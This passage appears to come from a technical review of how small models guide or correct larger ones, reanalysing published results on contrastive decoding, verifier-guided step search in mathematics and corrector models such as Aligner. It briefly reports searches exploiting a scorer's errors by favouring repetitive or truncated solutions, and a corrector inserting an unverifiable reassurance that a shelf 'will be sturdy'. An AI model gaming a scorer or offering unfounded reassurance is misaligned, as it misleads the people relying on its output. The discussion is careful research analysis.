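| TriviaQA | 72.2 | 69.9 | −2.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 60.0 | 57.8 | −2.2 |

The loss on OpenBookQA is 11 answers out of 500, which could be chance. The loss on TriviaQA is less likely to be chance because that test has thousands of questions, but its answer key marks many correct answers wrong. When the researchers checked 100 answers marked wrong from each method, 46 were correct with contrast and 49 without. Applying those rates to all the answers marked wrong gives scores of about 83.7 with contrast and 85.8 without. The gap is still about 2 points, but with samples of only 100, its standard error is also about 2 points, so the check doesn't settle whether the loss is real. A lower β might also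 have avoided the loss, since the researchers didn't tune β for recall.

These losses are much smaller than the gain on GSM8K, but they matter because users often want facts and reasoning in the same answer, and the same β applies to every token. The logit offset caused no such loss on trivia, at least when the guide had been trained on trivia questions.

### What a hand check of 100 problems can show

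To find out where the reasoning gains came from, O'Brien and Lewis read solutions to 100 random GSM8K problems and assigned each wrong answer one main cause.

| Main cause | Without contrast | With contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 4 | 8 |
| Missing step | 22 | 20 |
| Misunderstanding | 24 | 21 |
| Excessive repetition | 4 | 3 |
| All errors | 54 | 52 |

They conclude that contrast makes arithmetic worse and logical reasoning better. This fits the theory, since even a small model often predicts the next digit of a simple sum correctly, but 100 problems are too few to establish it. If both methods had a true arithmetic error rate of 6%, two independent samples of 100 problems would differ by four or more errors about 30% of the time. The drops of two and three in the other rows are even weaker evidence. The counts in the rows also depend on one another, because a solution that no longer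 skips a step may contain an arithmetic error instead, which moves it to another row even if the model is no worse at arithmetic.

A separate test measured calculation alone, using bare multiplication and subtraction problems. Contrast lowered accuracy at all four target sizes, but by at most 0.8 points. It is fair to conclude that the gains on GSM8K don't come from better arithmetic, but much less clear that contrast makes arithmetic worse. A larger automatic comparison, of 26,000 sampled solutions with contrast and a matching set without, found that contrast reduced copying from the question. Copying is the kind of bad habit, shared by both models, that subtracting the smaller model's scores should remove.

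### Newer models

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, lists better factuality as a benefit of contrastive decoding and sensitivity to the choice of weak model as a drawback. The 2023 recall scores don't support the claim about factuality. None of the newer studies described below reports trivia results for a recent instruction-tuned or reasoning model paired with a separate weak model, so it is unknown whether the recall loss persists in current models.

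Other evidence on sensitivity to β is mostly indirect. The only instruction-tuned target in the 2023 experiments, the 11B FLAN-T5, improved from 16.4 to 17.1 on GSM8K at β = 0.5 and to 17.4 at β = 1, the setting that had hurt the 65B Llama. Liu, Dong and colleagues tested three pairs built from Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a test of academic subjects. They compared the log-probabilities that the two models in each pair gave to the token contrastive decoding ranks first. The difference was less than 0.25 at 64% of positions, which at β = 0.5 changes the token's weight by no more than 13%. It was 8 or more at 3% of positions, which at the same β changes the weight by a factor of at least 55. Doubling β squares that factor but leaves most of the text nearly unchanged. A badly chosen β would therefore cause harm at only a few tokens, although these experiments left out the mask,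 which might have removed some of the extreme cases.

A very weak model may not be the best choice after fine-tuning, although *LightReasoner* (2025) repeats the usual advice that contrastive decoding needs a large gap in ability. In *Enhancing Learned Knowledge in LoRA Adapters Through Efficient Contrastive Decoding* (2025), a fine-tuned 7B Llama 2 target scored 27.1% alone, 28.4% with a 1.1B weak model and 33.1% with a 7B one. The 7B weak model was also fine-tuned, so its size may not explain the higher score.

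Some recent work does without a separate small model. *PruneCD* (2025), which aims to improve factual accuracy, makes its weak model by removing layers from the target. In *Thinking by Subtraction* (2026), Tang, Gao and colleagues use the target itself as the weak model, but give it a copy of the text in which placeholders replace the tokens it had written most confidently. They subtract the weak model's predictions only where the target is unusually unsure of the next token, reasoning that most tokens need no correction. With this method, Qwen3 models of 4B to 14B improved by about 3 to 5% on four sets of competition mathematics problems.

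The gains may not come from the contrast itself. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) found that, in models that describe images, the reported gains came from moving closer to greedy decoding. Qwen2.5-VL-7B mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture in 31.2% of descriptions with ordinary sampling, 28.8% with a contrastive method and 22.8% with greedy decoding. This could also explain the gains reported by Tang and colleagues, because their baseline samples at random and they say their subtraction sharpens the target's probabilities. It doesn't explain the main GSM8K results from 2023, where both the baseline and the contrastive method used greedy decoding. O'Brien and Lewis also tried the mask without the subtraction and found that it gave no benefit once they took a vote over many samples.

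*DoubtLess* (Luo and Chen, 2026) uses a different contrast that avoids penalising shared knowledge. A 0.6B model processes the text twice, once with an instruction to be brief and once with an instruction to double-check everything, and the difference between the two outputs is used to shift the logits of Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model. A fact stored in the small model raises the same token in both passes, so its effect largely cancels. The remaining difference mostly reflects whether to start another check, which a small model can assess even on a problem it couldn't solve.

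Across seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, this shortened the reasoning by 31%. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points overall, or about 14 of 1,584 runs, though Luo and Chen describe it as unchanged. Doctoral-level science questions alone account for a loss of that size. Accuracy on them fell by 2.4 points, from 68.7, and their reasoning was shortened by 46%, the largest cut of the seven. The drop could be due to chance, but some of the checks that the small model discouraged may have been useful.

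## Tracing failed searches in mathematics: how a scorer discards correct solutions

A scorer that chooses among a model's continuations can drop a correct solution before the model has finished writing it. This error is convenient to study in mathematics because researchers can have the model finish a dropped solution and then check the answer. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) used this approach in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* to find out why searches fail.

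### Searching one step at a time

Their method, step-level beam search, is chunk-level search in which each chunk is a line of working. The generator, the model that writes the solutions, proposes eight next steps for each partial solution, or path. A verifier, a model trained to score solutions, then scores the resulting candidates. A search that keeps 32 paths therefore compares 256 candidates at each step and drops 224.

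Yu and colleagues tested two kinds of verifier. An answer-forecasting verifier estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer. To train it, they sampled 50 or 100 solutions to each training problem and labeled every step in a solution 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Correct early steps are therefore labeled 0 when a later mistake makes the answer wrong, so the verifier has to learn from many solutions which openings usually succeed. A step-judging verifier predicts whether each step is correct, and it was trained on Math-Shepherd, a public dataset that labels each step separately. This verifier can't identify steps that are correct but don't help reach the answer.

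The generators were Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, models from 2023 and 2024, which the researchers trained further on GSM8K or MATH. Each verifier began as a copy of its generator, so the two were the same size. The answer-forecasting verifier learned from its generator's solutions, so it forecasts how that same model will finish a solution. This should make the test easier than most cases where a small model steers a larger one.

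### A lead that disappears

Yu and colleagues compared the search with plain sampling, in which the generator writes the same number of solutions independently. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution.

On GSM8K with one path, search with the step-judging verifier started more than 20 points ahead of plain sampling. By 16 paths it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. The answer-forecasting verifier lost its lead on MATH at only 4 paths. The approximate deficits at 32 paths were:

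| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-forecasting verifier | 10 points | 20 points |
| Step-judging verifier | 5 points | nearly 30 points |

The early lead overstates the search's advantage because the comparison counts only finished solutions, not all the text generated to reach them. The search writes eight candidates for every one it keeps, so it generates roughly eight times as much text as plain sampling. *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (2025), a follow-up by Yu, Li and Wang, reports figures that allow a fairer comparison, using Mistral 7B and an answer-forecasting verifier on GSM8K. One-path search covered 75.4% of problems and one plain sample covered 52.9%, but eight plain samples covered 84.7%. At roughly equal compute, the search was already behind on coverage. Its advantage is that it returns a single answer, while plain sampling still requires choosing among the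 eight.

Repeated selection explains why the search levels off. Suppose the search keeps at least one promising path 98% of the time at each step, independently of the other steps. After ten steps, it still has one only 82% of the time, and the generator is unlikely to recover in the other 18% of cases. Surviving paths also tend to share their openings, so one early mistake can spoil all of them, whereas each plain sample starts from scratch.

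The researchers also increased the number of candidates while still keeping eight paths. Coverage did not improve and sometimes fell. Best-of-N performance can also fall as candidates are added, but in this search that can happen at every step.

### Harder problems and held-out levels

MATH sorts its problems into five difficulty levels. The next table shows how many points of coverage the search gained or lost relative to plain sampling, with DeepSeekMath 7B as the generator. In the last two rows, the researchers left one level out of the training data and tested on it.

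| MATH level | Answer-forecasting, 1 path | Answer-forecasting, 32 paths | Step-judging, 1 path | Step-judging, 32 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| 4, held out | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| 5, held out | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

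With the answer-forecasting verifier, the loss at 32 paths grows steadily with difficulty, from 3.1 points to 23.9. Some of this growth would occur with any imperfect scorer. If the generator can solve nearly every easy problem within 32 attempts, however they are chosen, the search has little coverage to lose. The pattern is still a problem for the method, because people use search mainly on problems that plain sampling rarely solves.

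Holding out a level increased the answer-forecasting verifier's loss by 6.5 points at level 4 and 8.9 at level 5. The step-judging verifier's loss grew by only 2.3 and 1.3 points, but that loss was already much larger. Yu and colleagues suspect that Math-Shepherd's noisy and partly missing labels made this verifier worse. Math-Shepherd's solutions also came from a different model, so the verifier was trained less on the kind of text it had to judge.

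The researchers also retrained the generator without the held-out level, so the held-out rows don't isolate the effect of the verifier's unfamiliarity with the problems. A generator with less confident predictions produces fewer good candidates, which makes the verifier's task harder even if it scores candidates just as accurately.

### Finding the step where a search failed

A search can fail because the generator never wrote a promising path or because the verifier dropped every promising path it was given. To separate these causes, Yu and colleagues examined searches that kept eight paths out of 64 candidates:

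1. Take each partial path and have the generator complete it several times, 4 times for GSM8K and 16 for MATH.
2. Call the path valid if any completion reaches the right answer.
3. At each step, check whether the candidates included a valid path and whether the search kept one.
4. If there was no valid candidate, count a generation failure. If there were valid candidates and the search dropped them all, count a selection failure.

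They did this only for the answer-forecasting verifier. Selection accounted for most failures in every setting:

| | Generation | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, DeepSeekMath | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| GSM8K, Mistral | 16.5% | 83.5% |
| MATH, DeepSeekMath | 20.0% | 80.0% |
| MATH, Mistral | 22.9% | 77.1% |
| Level 4 held out | 15.7% | 84.3% |
| Level 5 held out | 18.8% | 81.2% |

These shares depend on a generous definition of a valid path. If a problem were so hard that all 64 candidates were equally poor, with each completion having a 1-in-200 chance of reaching the right answer, about five candidates would still count as valid by luck after 16 completions each. Any choice of eight candidates would miss all five about half the time. This would count as a selection failure even though no verifier could have chosen better. Most selection failures occurred where valid paths were a small fraction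 of the candidates, which is consistent with the verifier failing to find rare good paths but also with this kind of luck.

The opposite error is also possible. A path with a 10% chance of success passes the test only 34% of the time with four completions, so the researchers probably missed some good paths on GSM8K and counted too many generation failures. The exact split is therefore uncertain.

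Two other results make it likely that the verifier was the main problem. Plain sampling solved many problems that the search missed, so the generator was able to solve them. When Yu and colleagues increased the number of candidates at the first step to as many as 256, more problems had a valid path available, but how often the verifier kept one rose only slightly, levelled off or even fell. A verifier that overrates some bad paths would cause such a fall, which lucky completions alone wouldn't explain.

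### Relying less on the scores

Yu and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the search's dependence on the verifier. The first draws paths at random, with probabilities set by a softmax of their scores, much as soft best-of-N does with whole answers. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. The second completes each path once and uses the same verifier to score the finished solution. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, a selection kept at least one valid path when one was available.

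| | GSM8K | MATH | Level 4 held out | Level 5 held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, temperature 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| Random, temperature 1 | 2.0 | 5.4 | 11.8 | 10.3 |
| Random, temperature 10 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Score of one completion | 1.8 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 2.5 |

At a temperature of 10, the best-rated candidate is only about 11% more likely to be drawn than the worst, because the verifier's scores lie roughly between 0 and 1. This nearly random selection kept a valid path more often than following the verifier did, by about 11 points on held-out levels.

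This doesn't make the verifier's scores worthless, because the measure rewards variety by requiring only one of the eight kept paths to be valid. If a quarter of the 64 candidates are valid, eight random picks include at least one valid path about 91% of the time, whereas the eight highest-scoring paths may all share the same mistake. Random selection also keeps many bad paths, and if every selection were random, the search would amount to plain sampling with more computation. The researchers didn't report final coverage for either remedy, so these gains might not lead to more solved problems.

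Using the score of one completion gave smaller gains. Averaging that score equally with the original score did worse than using the completion's score alone, and slightly lowered success on MATH. The verifier was apparently better at judging finished solutions than unfinished ones, as expected, since finished solutions contain all the evidence.

In the follow-up, the researchers made the amount of randomness depend on how familiar each path is. They added ten small components to the verifier and trained them so that their scores agree on text like the training data and vary on other text. The search repeatedly draws a random combination of the components and keeps the path that this combination scores highest, so an unfamiliar path sometimes survives despite a low average score.

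| Coverage on GSM8K | 1 path | 8 paths | 16 paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 52.9 | 84.7 | 90.8 |
| Ordinary search | 75.4 | 84.0 | 85.8 |
| Uncertainty-aware search | 67.8 | 87.5 | 90.5 |

The change recovered nearly all the coverage lost at 16 paths, but this only brought the search level with plain sampling, which generates much less text. It also led to a loss of 7.6 points when there was only one path, because the search had no spare paths for exploring. Song, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, develop the same idea for step scorers. They prove that, under their assumptions, losses grow at a steady rate in an ordinary search but ever more slowly in one that allows for the scorer's uncertainty.

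### When only one answer counts

Coverage is the right measure if a checker can verify every solution perfectly, as a proof checker does in formal mathematics. Without such a checker, someone has to submit one answer, and a correct solution among 32 helps only if the selection rule picks it.

In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested a 7B Qwen2.5 generator with a 7B step scorer from the same family on 23 sets of mathematics problems, grading one submitted answer per problem. Best-of-8, which uses the scorer to pick one of eight samples, averaged 72.7% accuracy, compared with 71.9% for the better of two versions of beam search and 71.4% for majority vote. The difference between best-of-8 and beam search wasn't statistically significant, though beam search generated considerably more text. At least one of the eight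 samples was correct on 79.8% of problems, so selecting with the scorer lost about 7 points of accuracy.

Their results also show why judging finished solutions is safer. The scorer's ratings correlated with the correctness of the final answer at about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but at only 0.37 ten steps earlier. A search that always expanded the highest-rated unfinished path scored just 46.0%. Keeping the best of 20 candidate steps instead of the best of 6 did not help (71.2% against 71.6%). Yu and colleagues had similarly found no benefit from adding candidates.

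Search had looked more promising in an influential earlier study, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (2024), by Snell, Lee and colleagues. They used Google's PaLM 2-S* to solve 500 MATH problems, with a step scorer tuned from the same base model. Unlike Yu and colleagues, they gave beam search and best-of-N the same number of candidates, from 4 to 256. Beam search was clearly better with few candidates, but its lead shrank as the number grew, and it often did worse than best-of-N.

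The search exploited the scorer by selecting some solutions that ended in repetitive steps, which added almost nothing, and others that were only one or two steps long. Looking up to three steps ahead before scoring a path generally made results worse at the same budget. Snell and colleagues regard this as further exploitation of the scorer, but their budget includes the extra steps, which alone could explain the worse results.

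Snell and colleagues' findings on difficulty seem to contradict those of Yu and colleagues, whose later study found that search lost most on hard problems. Snell and colleagues sorted problems into five groups by how often the generator solved them. On the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as the budget grew. On the next two it consistently beat best-of-N, and on the hardest group no method helped much.

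The difference in measures can explain why these results seem to conflict. On a hard problem, 32 plain samples may include only one correct solution. Coverage counts the problem as solved, but best-of-N will often submit one of the 31 wrong answers. A search may lead several paths to the right answer on some hard problems, making that answer easier to pick, but drop every good path on others. Search can therefore reduce coverage and still improve the accuracy of submitted answers.

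### Scorers smaller than the generator

None of these experiments used a scorer smaller than its generator. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) included such pairs in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*. They combined step scorers of 1.5B to 72B parameters with generators of 0.5B to 72B on 500 MATH problems and the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. But the result in their title used a scorer larger than its generator, since the generator that beat the 405B model had 1B parameters and their smallest scorer had 1.5B.

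Step-by-step search worked better than best-of-N with small Qwen2.5 generators but worse with large ones. With the 72B generator, best-of-N was the best method at every difficulty level. Liu, Gao and colleagues reason that a strong generator doesn't need help with individual steps. Scorers may also judge a stronger model's unfinished work less reliably, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The experiment also provides little evidence about hard problems, because the 72B generator solved 76% of the MATH problems in more than 80% of its attempts.

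They conclude that a 7B scorer can achieve strong results when it supervises a 72B generator. The published scores give only limited support for this, because they report the best combination of scorer and method for each generator:

| Generator | One answer | Majority vote | Best use of a scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 76.8 | 83.6 | 91.0 |
| 14B | 80.2 | 85.6 | 91.0 |
| 32B | 82.4 | 87.0 | 90.6 |
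| 72B | 83.8 | 87.2 | 91.8 |

The 7B generator's score of 91.0 matches the one they report elsewhere with the 72B scorer. With a 7B scorer, the same generator reached 88.0, so using the larger scorer led to 15 more correct answers out of 500. The 72B generator's score of 91.8 may also depend on a large scorer. Either way, its improvement over a majority vote is 4.6 points, compared with 7.4 for the 7B generator.

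Factors other than size also mattered. With an 8B Llama generator, search using three scorers of 7B or 8B did worse than a majority vote that ignored scores, while search with the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math scorers kept improving as the budget grew. The three weak scorers had been trained on other models' solutions, and Liu, Gao and colleagues argue that using such a scorer at every step traps the search among poor solutions. With those scorers, best-of-N usually worked better than search. Snell and colleagues had a similar problem with a scorer they trained on human-labelled solutions by GPT-4. When it scored PaLM 2's solutions, even best-of-N exploited its errors.

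But unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, since the Skywork scorers weren't trained on Llama 3's solutions either. Their training data came partly from the older Llama 2 and partly from Qwen models. The quality of the labels may matter more. The Qwen2.5-Math team used another model to remove wrong steps marked as correct, and Liu, Gao and colleagues credit this for making high scores from the Qwen2.5-Math scorers more trustworthy.

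Liu, Gao and colleagues also print examples of scorers giving low marks to correct steps, missing clear errors and penalising the wrong step. In one example, the task is to find the smallest multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. A search guided by one 8B scorer ended at 660, which breaks the digit rule, yet the scorer gave it 0.81. With a different 8B scorer, the same generator tried longer and longer numbers until it reached the correct answer, 2220, which also scored 0.81. The first scorer had been trained on shorter solutions and tended to favour them. They report that such errors occur even on the kind of problem the scorers were trained on.

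The evidence supports part of the pattern when the scorer is smaller than its generator. Once the generator was large, choosing among finished solutions worked better than choosing among steps, and any scorer helped less. These comparisons used submitted answers, so they don't show whether a small scorer also makes a large generator's search fall behind plain sampling in coverage. Liu, Gao and colleagues also didn't complete the dropped paths to see how many were valid. Repeating Yu and colleagues' test with a 72B generator and scorers from 1.5B to 72B would measure how many correct solutions a small scorer discards.

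## Before-and-after comparisons of corrector edits: repairs and new errors

A corrector's mistakes are easier to count than a guide's because the target model's answer exists before the corrector changes it. Researchers can grade both versions and see which answers improved and which got worse. Many studies publish only the overall change, which can hide a large number of answers that the corrector made worse.

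### The four outcomes of an edit

If every answer is either right or wrong, an edit has four possible outcomes:

| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | Kept | Damaged |
| Wrong before | Repaired | Still wrong |

The repair rate, r, is the share of wrong answers that the corrector makes right. The damage rate, d, is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If the target model's accuracy is a, the corrector repairs a fraction (1 − a)r of all answers and damages a fraction ad, so

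$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)\,r - a\,d$$

Suppose a corrector repairs 30% of wrong answers and damages 5% of right ones. If the target model gets 60 of 100 questions right, the corrector repairs 12 of the 40 wrong answers and damages 3 of the 60 right ones, a gain of 9 points. If the target gets 90 right, the corrector repairs 3 and damages 4.5 on average, a loss of 1.5 points. The corrector is equally skilled in both cases, but the stronger model has fewer wrong answers to repair and more right ones to damage.

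The change is zero when a = r/(r + d), which is about 86% here. This corrector helps any model below that accuracy and harms any model above it. If the rates stayed fixed, applying the corrector repeatedly would move every model's accuracy towards 86%. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same condition and points out how strict it becomes for strong models. At 95% accuracy, even a corrector that repaired every wrong answer would lower accuracy if it damaged more than one in 19 right answers.

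The repair rate probably falls as the target model improves, because the remaining errors are harder. In *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner* (2023), GPT-4 corrected 37.5% of Llama-2-70B's wrong solutions to MATH problems and 26.9% of GPT-3.5's, but only 217 of 2,696 (8%) of its own. Assuming a fixed repair rate therefore probably overstates how well a corrector works on strong models, unless its damage rate also falls.

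### Studies that count damaged answers

Accuracy before and after editing doesn't determine how often a corrector repairs wrong answers or how often it damages right ones. Reitich illustrates this with published results in which GPT-4 revised its own answers to 200 school mathematics problems and its score fell from 191 to 183. GPT-4 may have repaired none of its nine wrong answers and damaged eight right ones, or repaired all nine and damaged seventeen.

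Reitich recorded what happened to each answer in several experiments. In one, a model solved 500 arithmetic problems alone, then solved them again after reading another model's worked solutions. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), 29 open models revised their own answers without any new information. Neither study used a small trained corrector, but their counts show how the formula works with real models. BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

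| Model and task | Accuracy before | Repaired | Damaged | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 after reading Mistral's solutions, arithmetic | 83.8% | 32 of 81 (40%) | 114 of 419 (27%) | −16.4 |
| Mistral after reading Llama 3.2's solutions, arithmetic | 34.6% | 263 of 327 (80%) | 10 of 173 (6%) | +50.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B revising itself, GSM8K | 17.4% | 381 of 1,089 (35%) | 44 of 230 (19%) | +25.5 |
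| Llama-3.1-70B revising itself, BoolQ | 89.3% | 122 of 349 (35%) | 159 of 2,921 (5%) | −1.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B revising itself, BoolQ | 85.8% | 96 of 463 (21%) | 40 of 2,807 (1%) | +1.7 |

The two Llama-3.1 models had the same repair rate, and a much smaller share of the 70B model's right answers became wrong. The 70B model still lost accuracy because it started at 89%, compared with 17% for the 8B model, so it had few wrong answers to repair and many right ones that could become wrong.

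However, the 8B model's starting score is suspiciously low. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B scored 81.6% on GSM8K before any correction. Zhang marked answers wrong if the software couldn't read them, so many of the 381 repairs may have fixed badly formatted or unfinished answers instead of bad reasoning. In the tests that began at 81.6%, CRITIC, a correction method that gives the model feedback from outside tools, lowered the score to 69.1%.

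Damage rates from different papers aren't always comparable. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) divides the number of damaged answers by all answers, not just those that were initially correct. By that definition, the 8B model's damage rate on GSM8K would be 3.3% instead of 19.1%.

Zhang found that revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ and 10 of 28 on GSM8K. When 11 models were tested on BoolQ with five revision instructions, every instruction lowered average accuracy. A neutral instruction lowered it least, while stronger encouragement to change the answer introduced more errors than it fixed.

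Giving a model extra material can do more harm than asking it to revise. Reitich had a model revise 357 short programs that already passed their tests. The model broke 28 without help and 100 when it also received material written by another model. Poor advice from a small model could therefore mislead a large model that would otherwise have left a correct answer alone.

### A small rewriter pulls models towards its own level

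Vernikos, Bražinskas and colleagues (2023), in *Small Language Models Improve Giants by Rewriting Their Outputs*, trained a 250M-parameter corrector to combine several drafts from a large model into one answer. For grammar correction, they trained it on drafts from Google's PaLM-62B, then used it on drafts from PaLM models of three sizes. The scores combine the share of changes that were right with the share of errors fixed, giving more weight to the first.

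| Target model | Target alone | Corrector reads one draft | Corrector reads five drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-8B | 48.6 | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| PaLM-62B | 59.9 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| PaLM-540B | 65.4 | 63.6 | 65.2 |

The corrector raised the weakest model's score by 13 points but slightly lowered the strongest one's. Given one draft, it reduced the gap between the largest and smallest models from almost 17 points to about 2. All three results are close to the 59.4 that the same small model scored when Vernikos and colleagues trained it to do the task alone. The formula predicts this for a corrector that rewrites heavily, although the task isn't scored as simply right or wrong and the paper doesn't report how many drafts the corrector made worse. The 540B model's drafts were also unlike those the corrector was trained on, which may have added to the drop in its score.

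Another test fits the same explanation. Changing the examples in PaLM-62B's prompt lowered its own score from 59.9 to as low as 56.2, but the corrected score stayed between 62.3 and 62.9. Vernikos and colleagues rightly present this as robustness to bad prompts. It also suggests that the corrector's output depends only weakly on how good the large model's draft is, and that a better large model would therefore add little.

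Giving the small model the large model's drafts can make its output worse. On one-sentence news summaries, the 250M model scored 16.98 without PaLM's drafts and 16.50 with them, on a measure of word pairs shared with a reference summary. PaLM alone scored below 12, and Vernikos and colleagues attribute the small model's lower score to PaLM's poor drafts.

### Aligner's results on eleven target models

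In 2024, Ji and colleagues tested their corrector, Aligner, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and eight open models of 7B to 70B parameters. For helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4 and human annotators compared each corrected answer with the original, and the paper reports a net win rate:

$$\text{net win rate} = \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{wins} + \text{losses} + \text{draws}}$$

A corrector with a net win rate of 20% could have improved 20 of 100 answers and left the rest alone, or improved 60 and made 40 worse. A developer deciding whether to use it would want to know which of these happened.

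The table shows some of the results for the 7B corrector. HarmfulQA consists of harmful requests, and the judges scored helpfulness on them without considering safety. Truthfulness is the change in performance on TruthfulQA.

| Target model | Empathy | Helpfulness (HarmfulQA) | Harmlessness (HarmfulQA) | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | +99.4 | +38.2 | +70.7 | +11.8 |
| Vicuna-33B | +89.3 | −1.0 | +33.6 | +3.2 |
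| Llama-2-7B-Chat | +95.6 | −5.7 | +22.1 | +1.5 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | +95.0 | −6.6 | +4.1 | +9.1 |
| GPT-4 | +27.7 | +16.3 | +28.0 | −1.2 |

Most scores rose, and Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, gained much more than the stronger models. The clearest loss was Llama-2-70B-Chat's −6.6% in helpfulness, which means that, of its 700 answers, about 46 more got worse than got better. Some loss of helpfulness is acceptable when a model stops answering harmful requests, but Llama-2-70B-Chat was already safe and gained only 4.1% in harmlessness.

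All three sizes of corrector lowered GPT-4's truthfulness, by 0.2 to 1.2%. The largest drop amounts to about ten of the 817 questions, so it could be due to chance. The results still contradict the paper's claim that the 7B corrector improved GPT-4 on all five test sets.

On MATH problems, the 7B corrector raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's score by 12.8% and GPT-4's by 0.1%. Ji and colleagues partly attribute the corrector's good results outside its training data to its tendency to copy answers when uncertain. Copying would explain the tiny change in GPT-4's score, but so would about equal numbers of repairs and new errors.

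GPT-4 also criticised and revised its own answers. This raised helpfulness by 26.6% and harmlessness by 15.3%, while the 7B corrector raised them by 17.5% and 26.9%. The small corrector therefore contributed mainly a stricter safety standard, which it had learned from revised examples.

### Correcting one sentence at a time

*Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the corrector during generation. The target model writes a sentence, the corrector copies or rewrites it, and the target continues from the corrected text. If the corrector fixes a wrong step in a calculation, the target can build on the right one, so the corrector doesn't have to redo the rest.

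A bad edit carries forward in the same way. If a corrector spoils 2% of the sentences it reads and the target never recovers, a 20-sentence answer has a 33% chance of being spoiled. There is also no complete unedited answer to fall back on, because the target wrote every later sentence in response to edited text.

Lou and colleagues used a 2B corrector to edit Llama-2-70B-Chat's output one sentence per round, and measured net win rates against the uncorrected model after different numbers of rounds. They number the rounds from zero.

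| Round | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +46.9 | +70.9 | +76.1 | +73.4 | +41.2 | +9.9 |
| Harmlessness | −30.6 | −32.7 | +9.7 | −23.1 | +36.0 | +22.2 |

The paper's main gains, 41.2% in helpfulness and 36.0% in harmlessness, both come from round 7, where harmlessness was highest. Three rounds later, most of the helpfulness gain had disappeared, which Lou and colleagues attribute to wordiness. Harmlessness was worse than the uncorrected model's in six of the first seven rounds. It also swung by more than 40 points between neighbouring rounds, and they blame an unstable evaluation method for such fluctuations. These figures can't show whether early bad edits caused later problems. Researchers could test this by inserting a known error into an early sentence and measuring how often the target recovers.

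In mathematics, an 8B corrector raised Llama-3-70B's accuracy by 3.5 points on 700 problems from the three easier levels of MATH. A 70B corrector raised it by 3.6 points after 15 rounds. The 8B corrector's gain amounts to about 25 more repairs than new errors, which could mean 25 repairs and no new errors, or 125 repairs and 100 new errors. Because the test left out the two hardest levels, it provides little evidence about problems where a small corrector would struggle to follow the reasoning.

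### Wrong facts, lost detail, changed tone and refusals

An edit can make an answer false or make it worse in other ways, and factual editors show why these two kinds of damage need separate measurements. The 7B editor in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024) reads an answer alongside five passages retrieved from Wikipedia, marks phrases or sentences for deletion and suggests replacements. For *PURR* (2023), Chen, Pasupat and colleagues had a large model insert errors into text, then trained a compact editor to remove them using evidence. Both editors use outside evidence, so they don't need more knowledge than the target model, but they must recognise when that evidence is irrelevant or incomplete.

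*FRED* (2025) tests editors fine-tuned from Microsoft's Phi-4 and the smaller Phi-4-mini. It scores an edited passage by checking its individual statements against a reference document. Both editors improved the scores on general and financial text. But the test passages already contained errors, so the results don't show how often the editors would introduce errors into a correct passage.

The percentage of statements that are true also does not account for lost detail. A passage with eight true statements and two false ones scores 80%. An editor that deletes both false statements and three of the eight true ones raises the score to 100%. Counting the true statements that remain would show the loss.

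Changes in length are a rough sign of lost or added detail. Aligner cut the average length of Llama-2-70B-Chat's answers by 26%, but increased GPT-4's by 61% and more than tripled Claude 2's. Ji and colleagues use these figures to argue that the judges weren't just rewarding length. It's impossible to tell from length alone whether the shorter answers lost only padding.

One of their examples combines several kinds of damage. A user reports building a shelf from odd parts, and Llama-2-70B-Chat offers to help with any concerns about its stability or durability. The 13B corrector removes the mention of stability and durability and adds, "I'm sure your shelf will be sturdy and functional", which it has no way to verify. It follows this with a long, rambling sentence of encouragement. The edit makes the answer warmer, which is what the empathy test measures, but less careful. The pairing's net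 win rate on that test was 94.6%.

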